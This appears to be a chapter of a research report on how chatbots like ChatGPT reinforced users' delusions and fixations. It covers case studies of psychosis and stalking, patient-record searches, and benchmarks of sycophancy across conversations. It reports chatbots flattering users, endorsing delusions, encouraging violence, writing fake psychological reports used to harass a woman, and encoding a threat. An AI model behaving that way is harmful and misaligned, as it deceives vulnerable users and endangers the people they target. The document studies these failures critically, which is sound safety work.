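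He began writing to ChatGPT much more. This intense use lasted eight weeks, and over about four of them he built an elaborate set of beliefs. He thought he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could influence world events. He and ChatGPT called it "the Herd", and he believed it went back to a force present at the beginning of the universe. He believed his own contribution was a method of predicting the stock market that would shield Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025.

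Psychiatrists would call the student's beliefs delusions of grandeur, because they gave him enormous importance, and delusions of reference, because he found a personal meaning in unrelated events. Colin's belief about the minister's green tie is also a delusion of reference. A chatbot that only agreed with Colin would add nothing new to his belief, but ChatGPT gave the student new material by connecting his thoughts to the news. It also called his ideas groundbreaking and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

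He soon disclosed them. He contacted several politicians and spent two days in the grounds of parliament, where the security service asked him to leave. The visit was an approach by the definition that James and colleagues use. Like the advisers in the royal police files, he was motivated by a wish to help rather than a personal grievance.

His family brought him to a psychiatric hospital. He agreed to be admitted, but the doctors later detained him and injected him against his will with lorazepam, a benzodiazepine sedative. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and its replies kept confirming his beliefs. Østergaard and Munkholm found no reply in the log that treated his condition as a cause for concern. He left on the fifth day with a prescription for olanzapine, an antipsychotic, which he never took. He later said that he had still been psychotic when he left, and had known what to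 do and say to get out.

Three weeks later the delusions had gone, and he recognised that he had been psychotic. At three months he had graduated and was applying for jobs, though he felt fragile and doubted himself. After seven months he had no symptoms and was working full time.

His doctors had paid little attention to ChatGPT while he was on the ward. The connection emerged about six months after his discharge, when he read an article in Weekendavisen about chatbots and delusions. The newspaper had looked for a Danish case without finding one, so he phoned the journalist. Munkholm read the log to prepare for an interview with the same journalist, and it changed the diagnosis. The doctors had hesitated between a short-lived psychotic disorder and mania, a state of abnormally high energy and elated or irritable mood, because the student had been sleeping normally and had not been spending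 more than usual. They learned only from the log how grandiose he had become. Like Calocane's doctors, the student's doctors lacked an important record, but their patient had it on his own account and might have shown it to them if they had asked.

### Whether ChatGPT made him ill

The student is certain that he would not have become psychotic without ChatGPT. Østergaard and Munkholm write that they "fully agree", though they accept that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. They point out that earlier case reports had other possible explanations. In one, a 26-year-old woman believed she could communicate with her dead brother, but she had depression, was taking a stimulant for attention deficit disorder and had been short of sleep. In another, a man had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine before ChatGPT affirmed his "spiritual awakening". The student had nothing comparable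 in his history.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because mania often begins in early adulthood, and everyone who has a first episode was free of mania until then. A few stressful months can bring on an episode. Mania also makes people talkative and active, so writing to a chatbot for hours may be an early symptom, and the 200 pages of diary could have been the first sign of the illness. The delusions appeared after the heavy use began, which favours the authors' view, but the slow start of a psychiatric illness is hard to date, even with a complete log.

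The paper also compares the student's case with a model that other researchers had derived from press reports. In that model, a person starts with practical questions, comes to trust the chatbot, keeps returning to one theme, and gradually stops checking it against reality. In the paper's view, the case fits perfectly. Taylor's fits quite well too, starting from the novel. But the model describes an order of events, and a person whose illness was developing anyway could pass through the same stages.

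*Chatbots and delusions*, an earlier article by Østergaard, proposes that a chatbot would be more likely to bring on mania by lifting the user's mood and self-esteem, keeping pace with racing thoughts, feeding hypersexuality or reducing their sleep than by reinforcing false beliefs. The student's sleep and sexual interest had not changed, which leaves the first two routes. He found the conversations exhilarating, and they made him feel very special. If those routes matter most, replies that politely questioned his stock market method might still have done harm if they came at any hour and with constant enthusiasm.

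The log is good evidence that ChatGPT strengthened the student's delusions and supplied some of their content. But the only evidence on whether he would have stayed well without ChatGPT is his opinion and his doctors'. Østergaard had also been looking for such a case. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes the many messages Østergaard has received since 2023 from users and their relatives, and his call for clinicians to publish case reports.

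### Two endings

| | Alex Taylor | The Danish student |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier illness | Bipolar disorder and schizophrenia; had stopped his medication | None, and none in the family |
| What ChatGPT supplied | A lover, an account of her murder, encouragement to take revenge | Praise, links between his ideas and the news, advice to keep quiet |
| What he wanted from public figures | Revenge on Altman and other executives | A hearing for his plan |
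| Contact with them | None reported | Messages to several politicians, two days in the grounds of parliament |
| Who noticed | His father | His family and the security service |
| Who responded | Armed police | A psychiatric hospital |
| How it ended | Police shot him dead | Left hospital on the fifth day; well and in work after seven months |

The two men differed in almost every row of the table, so we can't conclude from the last two rows that the police response led to one man's death and hospital care to the other's recovery. Taylor had two serious long-term illnesses and had stopped treating them, and he was grieving. By the time anyone came, he had hit his father, was holding a knife and wanted to die. Somebody would have had to take the knife away before any ward could admit him, and that would probably have been a job for the police even if a psychiatric nurse had come with them.

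It is also unclear how much the hospital helped the student. He was still psychotic when he left, and he never took the drug his doctors had prescribed for it. The sedatives, the quiet of the ward and his family's intervention may have helped, but episodes like his also end on their own. The man with the phone mast stopped his medication after his first admission and soon relapsed.

The two cases also became public in different ways. Newspapers wrote about Taylor because he had died. The student's story is known because he recovered well enough to recognise himself in an article, ring the journalist and consent to a case report. If the police had calmed someone down on the doorstep, the case would probably never have made the news, and a patient who left hospital still believing in the Herd would have had no reason to call.

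To find out whether the response matters, researchers would need to compare many people in a similar state, some of whom met a crisis team and some only the police. Taylor's case plausibly included a missed opportunity, as more than a week may have passed between Juliet's "death" and the shooting. His father could see his grief but did not know that Taylor had stopped taking his medication. A psychiatrist who had seen him in those days and asked to read the chats would have found the threats, the delusion and perhaps the wish to die. It is unclear whether he would have accepted help.

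### A search of 54,000 patient records

Cases like these don't show how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Østergaard's group tried to get closer to an answer by searching the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. Aarhus University's *New research* presents the study as support for the hypothesis that chatbots can worsen mental illness.

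The records covered 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the services between September 2022 and June 2025, and contained more than 10.7 million clinical notes. The team searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, suggested by ChatGPT. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers then read each note separately, decided whether it was compatible with harm from a chatbot, and discussed any disagreements.

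| What the notes described | Patients |
|---|---|
| Possible harm, all kinds | 38 |
| of which delusions | 11 |
| of which suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| of which an eating disorder | 5 |
| Apparently constructive use for mental health | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

Mania, depression, anxiety, obsessions and several other problems each accounted for fewer than five of the 38. Constructive uses, such as learning about a diagnosis, talking through problems and relieving loneliness, were nearly as common as the possible harms. Clinicians are more likely to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion than that it helped with a shopping list, so these counts may make chatbots look worse than they are for the average patient.

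The 38 are about 0.07% of all the patients, but that is not an estimate of how many suffered harm, because nobody had systematically asked the patients whether they used chatbots. The search could find only those whose clinicians had noted it. Aarhus University quotes Østergaard as calling the results the tip of the iceberg. Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over the period, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Such a search could easily miss a case like the student's, since ChatGPT got so little attention during the student's stay in hospital.

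The number could also be too high. "Compatible with" harm is a weak standard, and a patient whose delusions were already worsening might have begun to include a chatbot in them, as earlier patients included radios and satellites. The team had no comparison group of similar patients who did not use chatbots, and states that the study does not show cause and effect. Østergaard nevertheless thinks enough is known to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious, and wants clinicians to ask their patients about chatbots. Much less evidence is needed to justify asking than to justify advising caution, because asking takes a few minutes and could reveal what the student's doctors learned only months later. Danish privacy rules prevented the team from describing individual patients, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 11 people with delusions were preoccupied with a public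 figure.

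## Stalkers of private people who relied on ChatGPT

Court papers about stalkers usually identify the person the stalker was fixated on, who is rarely a public figure. Some stalkers want a relationship and others want redress for a wrong. The same motives appear in files on people fixated on royals and politicians. Prosecutors and victims' lawyers in the United States have described how some stalkers of private people used ChatGPT. These accounts add to the few cases known among people fixated on public figures.

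The comparison with people fixated on public figures has limits. A singer who has never heard of an admirer can't turn him down, but a woman at his gym can refuse him in person, complain to the manager and go to court, and he may treat each step as a new grievance. A former partner is even more exposed, because the stalker knows where she lives and who her parents are. If a man sends a minister a hundred emails, the minister's office keeps them together and can pass them to the police, but a private person has to collect the evidence and persuade the police herself. An approach in person is also a less useful warning sign when the stalker has already met his target.

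### Brett Dadig's search for a wife

Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old from the Pittsburgh area, ran a podcast that was largely about women and his wish to marry. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. According to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026), he harassed 11 women in five states between May and November 2025, many of whom he was romantically interested in. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations online, and talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. Two of them obtained court orders against him, and he violated both. When gyms banned him in one city, he went to another city.

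Prosecutors wrote in their earlier announcement, *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025), that Dadig relied on advice from "an artificial intelligence chatbot" when he tried to meet women at gyms. The indictment identifies it as ChatGPT. According to TribLive, a local news site, he called it his "therapist" and "best friend" and asked it about his future wife. It told him she would be fit and value her health, and that he might meet her at a gym. In *ChatGPT Encouraged a Violent Stalker, Court Documents Allege*, Landymore quotes more replies from the indictment. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to continue the podcast because it was creating "haters", which meant income, and told him that God's plan was for him to build a platform.

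None of these replies told him to follow or threaten anyone. Most people would give the same gym advice to a man who wanted to meet a woman who exercises. It was bad advice for a man who kept getting banned from gyms, but the published passages do not show whether he had told ChatGPT about the bans. The remarks about "haters" were probably more harmful, because if opposition meant that the podcast was working, he could count a frightened woman's complaint as a success.

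Much of this comes from Dadig himself. Landymore reports that Dadig talked about ChatGPT's help on his podcast, and Ward writes in *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* that he claimed ChatGPT encouraged him. He may have repeated the flattering replies and left out any warnings. According to the indictment, he "viewed ChatGPT's responses as encouragement to continue his harassing behavior", which describes how he took the replies. His guilty plea doesn't settle what effect the replies had, because prosecutors could convict him of stalking without proving anything about a chatbot.

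His lawyer told the court that Dadig had bipolar disorder, had been severely depressed for much of 2024, and had then become manic, with heavy spending, compulsive travel and grandiose thinking. An earlier lawyer, whom Ward quotes, said that Dadig's mental health had seemed to change about six months before the indictment. That would be around June 2025, about when the harassment began. Mania could explain much of his behaviour without ChatGPT. But Østergaard's theory would predict harm from replies containing praise and talk of God's plan, because they raise the mood and self-esteem of someone who is already manic.

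Dadig started as a relationship seeker, but he both threatened violence and made an approach. James and colleagues found that only 15% of the relationship seekers in a private risk-assessment company's files who made an approach had threatened violence. Rejection seems to have turned Dadig's courtship into a grievance, which may happen less often to people who admire a stranger from a distance.

He was also fixated on having a wife before he had settled on a particular woman. While he was in a Florida hospital after a bicycle accident, he photographed a nurse without her consent and called her his "wife" online. ChatGPT's description of his future wife could have fit thousands of women, so it could encourage him without mentioning any of them. Someone in love with one singer would have less use for advice about where to meet women, but might be just as receptive to being told to keep trying.

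In October 2026 the judge sentenced Dadig to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The sentence appears to be within the 41 to 51 months that the guidelines recommended. His lawyer said hospitals in Florida had admitted him three times in autumn 2025, but prosecutors say the harassment continued until November. Dadig was taking psychiatric medication by the time of his plea, but because he was in custody, nobody could tell whether it would have stopped him.

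### A former boyfriend's psychological reports

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe, alleging that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. The allegations in the *Complaint* (2026), filed by her lawyers, Edelson PC, are untested. The *Complaint* says in a footnote that she did not have direct access to his chats, and that her lawyers relied on documents he had sent her, his descriptions of the conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her.

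Harrison Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, first used ChatGPT to talk through his breakup with Doe in 2024. He became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea, which causes breathing to stop repeatedly during sleep. Doe's lawyers allege that ChatGPT called it a "remarkable breakthrough", told him that powerful forces were watching him, and interpreted helicopters near his home as surveillance. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional, he answered that it had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

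In the same email, he wrote that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken" and had changed its assessment after "thousands of hours" of his input. This does not fit well with the allegation by Doe's lawyers that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no", because by his account it disagreed with him at first and he carried on until it stopped. He then treated its agreement as a scientific result. Colin could not have kept pressing his sister until she agreed, because she stopped visiting.

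ChatGPT also produced dozens of reports about Doe that imitated psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Another described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Several cited a clinical referencing style that does not exist. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

This man had a grievance against Doe as well as delusions about his discovery, and ChatGPT appears to have written material for him and made it seem authoritative. He told OpenAI that he was writing 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them. Querulants used to write their own letters. If people with a grievance against a politician use ChatGPT in the same way, their letters will be harder to screen, because a chatbot can tidy up the odd formatting and rambling that palace staff noticed. Persistence was one of the better signs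 that an aggrieved person would approach, but a thick file is weaker evidence of persistence when a chatbot has written most of it.

### The suspended account

Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI had several chances to stop him. Their account of what happened rests on evidence of varying strength.

| Date | What allegedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal | OpenAI's emails to him |
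| 29 August | OpenAI apologised and restored the account | OpenAI's email to him |
| 31 August | He sent OpenAI a link to a report naming Doe; staff replied with advice about logging in | Their emails |
| About 25 September | His list of chats included "Violence list expansion" | A screenshot he sent to Doe |
| 13–14 November | Doe asked OpenAI to ban him; it called her report "extremely serious and troubling" | Her emails |
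| 31 December | He left a voicemail threatening her legs, and used ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting she might be dead | The voicemail and the message |
| January 2026 | Police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon | Criminal charges |

If the emails are genuine, they are good evidence that OpenAI suspended the account and later restored it, but they do not show why it restored the account. The lawyers allege that an employee reviewed an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and decided that the suspension was a mistake. Doe knows of that title only from a screenshot he sent nearly four weeks after OpenAI had restored the account, so the conversation may not have existed when the employee reviewed the account.

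The original flag could also have been a false alarm. He had been writing about 400 million babies suffocating in the womb every night, and an automated filter might have mistaken this for a plan to kill people. An employee checking for weapons could then have correctly restored the account and still missed that he was pursuing a woman.

OpenAI's response to the November report is harder to justify. Doe gave the man's name and email address, described the reports about her, and asked for a permanent ban. She alleges that OpenAI promised to review the information and never wrote to her again. Nearly seven weeks later, he explicitly threatened her legs. A ban might not have prevented the threat, since he made it by telephone and could have opened another account or used a different chatbot, but it would have made the reports harder to produce.

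The lawyers also claim that ChatGPT encouraged his death threats. They cite the encoded message, in which he wrote that Doe had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. ChatGPT helped him deliver this threat by converting the sentence into Base64, a standard way of representing data as text, but that is different from urging him to make it.

After his arrest, a court found him unfit to stand trial and ordered him to a mental health facility. The state failed to move him there in time, and on 8 April 2026 the court ordered his release. According to the lawyers, he had received neither a trial nor the treatment that was meant to come first. Harrison Dupré reports that one of the lawyers told the San Francisco Standard that the man had threatened Doe again since his release.

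OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the lawsuit and had suspended the relevant accounts. It added that it had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards support, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe received in November, unless the company was referring to the alleged stalker's release.

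At an emergency hearing on 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm. The logs could show how often ChatGPT's replies had contradicted the man, what information it had about Doe, and whether "Violence list expansion" was a list of people.

### Futurism's ten cases

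The technology site Futurism reported in February 2026 that it had identified at least ten cases in which a chatbot, often ChatGPT, had fed a user's fixation on another person. Harrison Dupré writes that these cases resulted in domestic abuse, harassment and stalking. Such a fixation may rest on an imagined bond, a belief in a conspiracy or a supposed wrong. Dadig imagined a bond with women he barely knew, while Doe's former boyfriend believed in a conspiracy against his discovery and thought she had wronged him. C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, a law firm investigating possible claims against AI companies, notes that many of the stories Futurism collected began with casual use of a chatbot. Taylor and the Danish student had also used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks before their delusions developed.

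Evidence that a chatbot reinforced the fixation can vary greatly between these cases. A complete chat log can show what the chatbot contributed, and police records can confirm the stalking. A victim can describe what happened to her but, like Doe, may never have seen the conversations.

We also can't tell from ten cases how common the problem is. So many people use ChatGPT that some stalkers would use it even if it had no effect on stalking. Suppose that 1,000 stalkers discussed their targets with chatbots, and that the conversations made ten of them more dangerous and persuaded 50 to stop. A journalist could find the ten through victims, police reports and lawsuits, but the 50 would probably never make the news. The journalist would find the same ten cases whether chatbots had persuaded 500 people to stop or none.

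## What chat records and simulated users show about reinforcement

Newspapers and court papers quote only a few of a chatbot's replies. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically.

The team found some of these people through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. The team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. When the team could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and sometimes GPT-5.

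There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of content and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to find them. The model read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well it matched each definition. A score above a set cut-off counted as a match. On a sample of 560 messages, these labels agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time.

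| Content of the message | Chatbot | User |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 15.5% |
| Claims or assumes that the chatbot is sentient | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | – |
| Gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | – |
| Dismisses evidence against a belief | 2.7% | – |

The percentages are averages across the 19 people. The chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as the users did, but that does not mean the chatbots were leading the users. A chatbot's reply is usually longer than the message it answers, so it has more room for something delusional. The count also leaves out a user who types "go on" in the middle of a delusional conversation, because that message does not itself endorse a delusion.

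Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine had long discussions about whether AI was sentient. One decided to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future, and the chatbot responded with flattery. People like this resemble the advisers in the royal police files. Hostile fixation was much rarer in the logs.

All 19 users entered the study because something had gone wrong. People whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea had no reason to join a support group, and people who still believed everything it told them would not have thought it had harmed them. The study therefore can't show how often chatbots reinforce delusions. It also lacks logs from people who stayed well. GPT-4o may have praised all its users in two-thirds of its messages, in which case praise alone would not explain why these users became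 deluded.

### Replies to talk of violence

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing violent thoughts about others, and confirmed 82. Within the next three messages, the chatbot validated the user's anger 59.6% of the time, encouraged violence 33.3% and discouraged it 16.7%. Elsewhere the paper gives the figure for encouragement as 17%, perhaps because someone copied the discouragement figure by mistake.

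Even the 33.3% is doubtful. When the team checked ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, human raters agreed with only three of the labels. One message they rejected was about a game with imaginary quantum weapons. If the labels were equally inaccurate here, the true figure would be about 10%. They were probably better, because a reply to someone who has just talked about killing is more likely to concern real violence than a message from anywhere in the logs. Also, only two of the 19 users sent more than four of the 82 messages each, so the result may largely describe how a chatbot answered two people.

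One log closely matches Alex Taylor's story. When the user wrote that he would find a way to kill people at OpenAI, the model suggested that he first resurrect his AI girlfriend and then take revenge with her at his side. Moore and colleagues also print the reply about wanting blood that reporters quoted from Taylor's transcripts. The study and the press reports probably overlap, so we shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

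The chatbots did better when users wrote about suicide. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of the 69 messages, and encouraged self-harm after 9.9%. The published replies to Taylor followed the same pattern.

### The proposed feedback loop

In *Technological folie à deux* (2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, a mainly Oxford-based group of psychiatrists and AI researchers, proposed an explanation for how such conversations get worse. A folie à deux is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They think a person and a chatbot can do something similar.

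Suppose Colin tells a chatbot he thinks the minister's green tie is a reply to his letter. His sister would have told him this was nonsense, but she has stopped visiting. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the chatbot may agree and add that green often stands for permission. That remark stays in the conversation, and in some products a memory feature carries it into later ones, so the next answer builds on it. When Colin returns, he is more certain and states his guess as fact.

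| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| The user offers an unusual idea | Visible in the logs, although in some the chatbot supplied much of the theory |
| The model agrees and adds detail | Measured in the logs and in tests of many models |
| Earlier messages shape later replies | Measured within long conversations, but not for memory carried between them |
| The user becomes more certain | Inferred from the timing of delusional messages |
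| No outsider objects | Conjecture, though 16 of the 19 users wrote repeatedly of feeling alone |

The last step may also matter less than the theory suggests. One of the 19 users showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted the belief. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something secret. Taylor's father also objected, and Taylor hit him.

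Dohnány and colleagues tested their idea with 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, played a person with a set level of paranoia. Another copy played the chatbot and was instructed to respond in one of six ways, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's.

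The researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so it is not surprising that those chatbots did. The simulated user was also a language model, and it tended to go along with whatever it read, so it is a poor guide to how far a person would be swayed. The researchers accept that the simulation provides little evidence about human thinking, and they describe many aspects of the proposal as speculative.

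Some evidence about the effects of sycophancy comes from real people. Dohnány and colleagues report that users' moods follow the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies. They also cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. Dohnány and colleagues describe another study in which training a model to sound more empathetic also made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories and confirm users' mistakes. This is a particular problem for companion models, which are sold on their warmth.

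An extreme attitude is very different from a delusion. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so flattery might affect them more than it affects most people. Alternatively, someone already as certain as Colin may have little room to become more certain, and the greater danger may come from the new details a chatbot adds.

### Who influences whom

The logs don't rule out the possibility that these people would have become just as deluded without a chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether the chatbots' messages affected what the users wrote next.

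The statistical model treats each message as either delusional or not. Each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely. This effect starts at strength β and shrinks to βe^(−λt) after t turns, where λ is the rate of fading, so it halves every (ln 2)/λ turns. The model adds up the effects of all earlier messages to estimate the log-odds that the next one will be delusional. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

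| Influence of delusional messages | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The researchers then refitted the model without the chatbot's influence on the user, and it matched the logs much less well (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). The chatbot's messages therefore helped to predict what the user would write, even after allowing for what the user had already written.

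Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, which fits Chail's exchanges with Sarai. Mehta and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot's effect on the user lasted longer. But that effect became the larger of the two only after about two turns, and by then it raised the odds of another delusional message from the user by only about a fifth, on their figures. A single delusional reply from the chatbot therefore matters little, but a chatbot that keeps producing them could have a considerable effect.

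The strongest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would be delusional. Once a conversation has become delusional, the chatbot tends to continue in the same way, even if the user has written nothing delusional for several turns. If this is right, starting a new conversation with the memory feature switched off should remove much of the chatbot's tendency to continue the delusion, but not the user's.

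The timing still doesn't prove cause because, as with the Danish student, a developing illness could have driven both sides of the conversation. The labels may also exaggerate the link, because the labelling program was given the three preceding messages, and a delusional reply among them could have made it more likely to label the user's next message delusional. An experiment that randomly gave some deluded people a more agreeable chatbot would settle the question, but the researchers consider it unethical.

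### Chatbots and an escalating grievance

Many people who write angry letters to politicians have a grievance and no obvious delusion. In July 2026, ISD published the tests closest to their situation. Two analysts each held nine conversations with each of ten chatbots, posing as someone with hostile views about Jews, women or migrants. This person was merely curious in a third of the conversations, already convinced in another third, and looking for a way to act in the rest. Each conversation had ten prompts, for a total of 1,800 replies. The analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (endorsing or facilitating harm).

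| System | Type | Average risk | Replies scored 4 or higher, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
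| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |

Arya belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the far right. It often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned, but it argued strongly against violence. Among the other nine systems, the risk of the replies depended far more on the product than on the subject or how extreme the user was. A user looking for a way to act got replies about as risky as a user who was only curious (averages of 1.7 and 1.8), although a threat assessor would treat the two very differently.

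Nomi and Replika agreed uncritically in almost half of their replies, compared with 3% to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Some failures were irrelevant replies, as when Replika answered an antisemitic remark by thanking the user for a pair of jeans.

ISD concludes that companions carry a higher risk, with an average score of 2.0 against 1.5 for mainstream general-purpose systems. The comparison is not quite fair, because the analysts set up the companions as loyal, edgy and judgement-free friends, which encouraged them to agree. Character.ai, a companion, also scored lower than Gemini and Llama, so a product's category is an unreliable guide to its risk.

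Excluding Arya, the average risk score rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations it rejected extremist claims at first but was repeating them by the end. Replika's score rose by 0.8, DeepSeek's by 0.5 and ChatGPT's by 0.3, while Claude's did not rise. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the analysts pressed harder wherever they noticed a harmful or inconsistent answer, although a persistent querulant would do much the same.

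These beliefs have many adherents, so they are closer to what Meloy calls overvalued beliefs than to delusions. They also concern whole groups rather than one person. A chatbot trained to challenge antisemitism may not have been similarly trained to challenge a man who thinks one housing minister has ruined his life.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, published in The Defence Horizon Journal, reports a much smaller test. A single researcher spent up to a week in September 2025 posing as seven types of aggrieved extremist on one companion app, Ourdream AI. In 28% of interactions, the companion went along with the user all the way to explicit talk of violence. But a reply counted as reinforcement even if it only acknowledged what the user had said without challenging it, and each combination of extremist and companion was run only three times. Dominant companions, which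 the article identifies as the most dangerous, averaged 1.81 on a scale that went up to 5, against 1.66 for neutral ones. With so few runs and such varied results, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The app sometimes refused by insulting the user and treating the grievance as a weakness, an observation that deserves a better study. Such a refusal would count as a success in a test that recorded only whether the chatbot had refused, but a rejected suitor or a querulant might treat the insult as another grievance.

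### One message or a whole conversation

Suppose Colin's fortieth message asks what time the minister's constituency office opens. A tester who saw only that message would expect the chatbot to look up the opening hours, but one who had read the previous 39 would want it to ask why he was going.

Many safety tests give a model one message, or a short script, and judge the final answer. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that this misses how harm develops. Newer tests often last about five turns, but the harmful conversations clinicians hear about can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also objects that such tests cannot detect a gradual decline into psychosis.

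Scoring every reply can show whether a model reinforces a delusion more or less as a conversation continues. For example, two models might each give 12 replies, scored 0 for challenging a delusion, 1 for going along with it and 2 for adding to it. The first model scores 0 four times, then 1 four times, then 2 four times, and the second model's scores run in the reverse order. Both average 1, but the first ends up adding to the delusion while the second ends up challenging it. Testing only the first reply would favour the first model, and testing only the last would favour the second.

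Psychosis-bench, which Morrin and colleagues describe, uses this three-point scale in 12-turn scenarios. It also scores whether each reply helps with something harmful and counts how often the model suggests getting help. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) puts each of its 30 simulated users through two 16-turn conversations. The user grows more distressed in both but has a delusion in only one, so the researchers can separate a model's response to the delusion from its response to the distress.

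Testing chatbots with simulated users is inexpensive and harms no one, but the simulated users may be unrealistic. *SimAI* (2026) put 42 simulated vulnerable users in long conversations with three models. It leaves open whether such findings hold when experts play the patient or when real people use the chatbot.

Even a complete transcript doesn't show the person's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, point out that two people can write similar words while in very different mental states, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They suggest asking people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue, and then finding out how they slept. The answers would give direct evidence on whether users become more certain.

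### Newer models in old conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real conversations. They selected 589 extracts, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users, choosing ones in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. They gave a newer model the conversation up to and including one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. They then replaced that reply with the original chatbot's and repeated the process at the user's next message. GPT-5.1 scored the replies.

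| Replies from | Delusional content |
|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

Delusional content here includes the chatbot's claims to be conscious or to have abilities it lacks, as well as its agreement with the user's delusion. Every model did better than the original chatbots, but so did a second run of GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The researchers had picked the worst moments, so some of the improvement is regression to the mean. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the 50.3% from GPT-4o's second run, and the improvement is still large.

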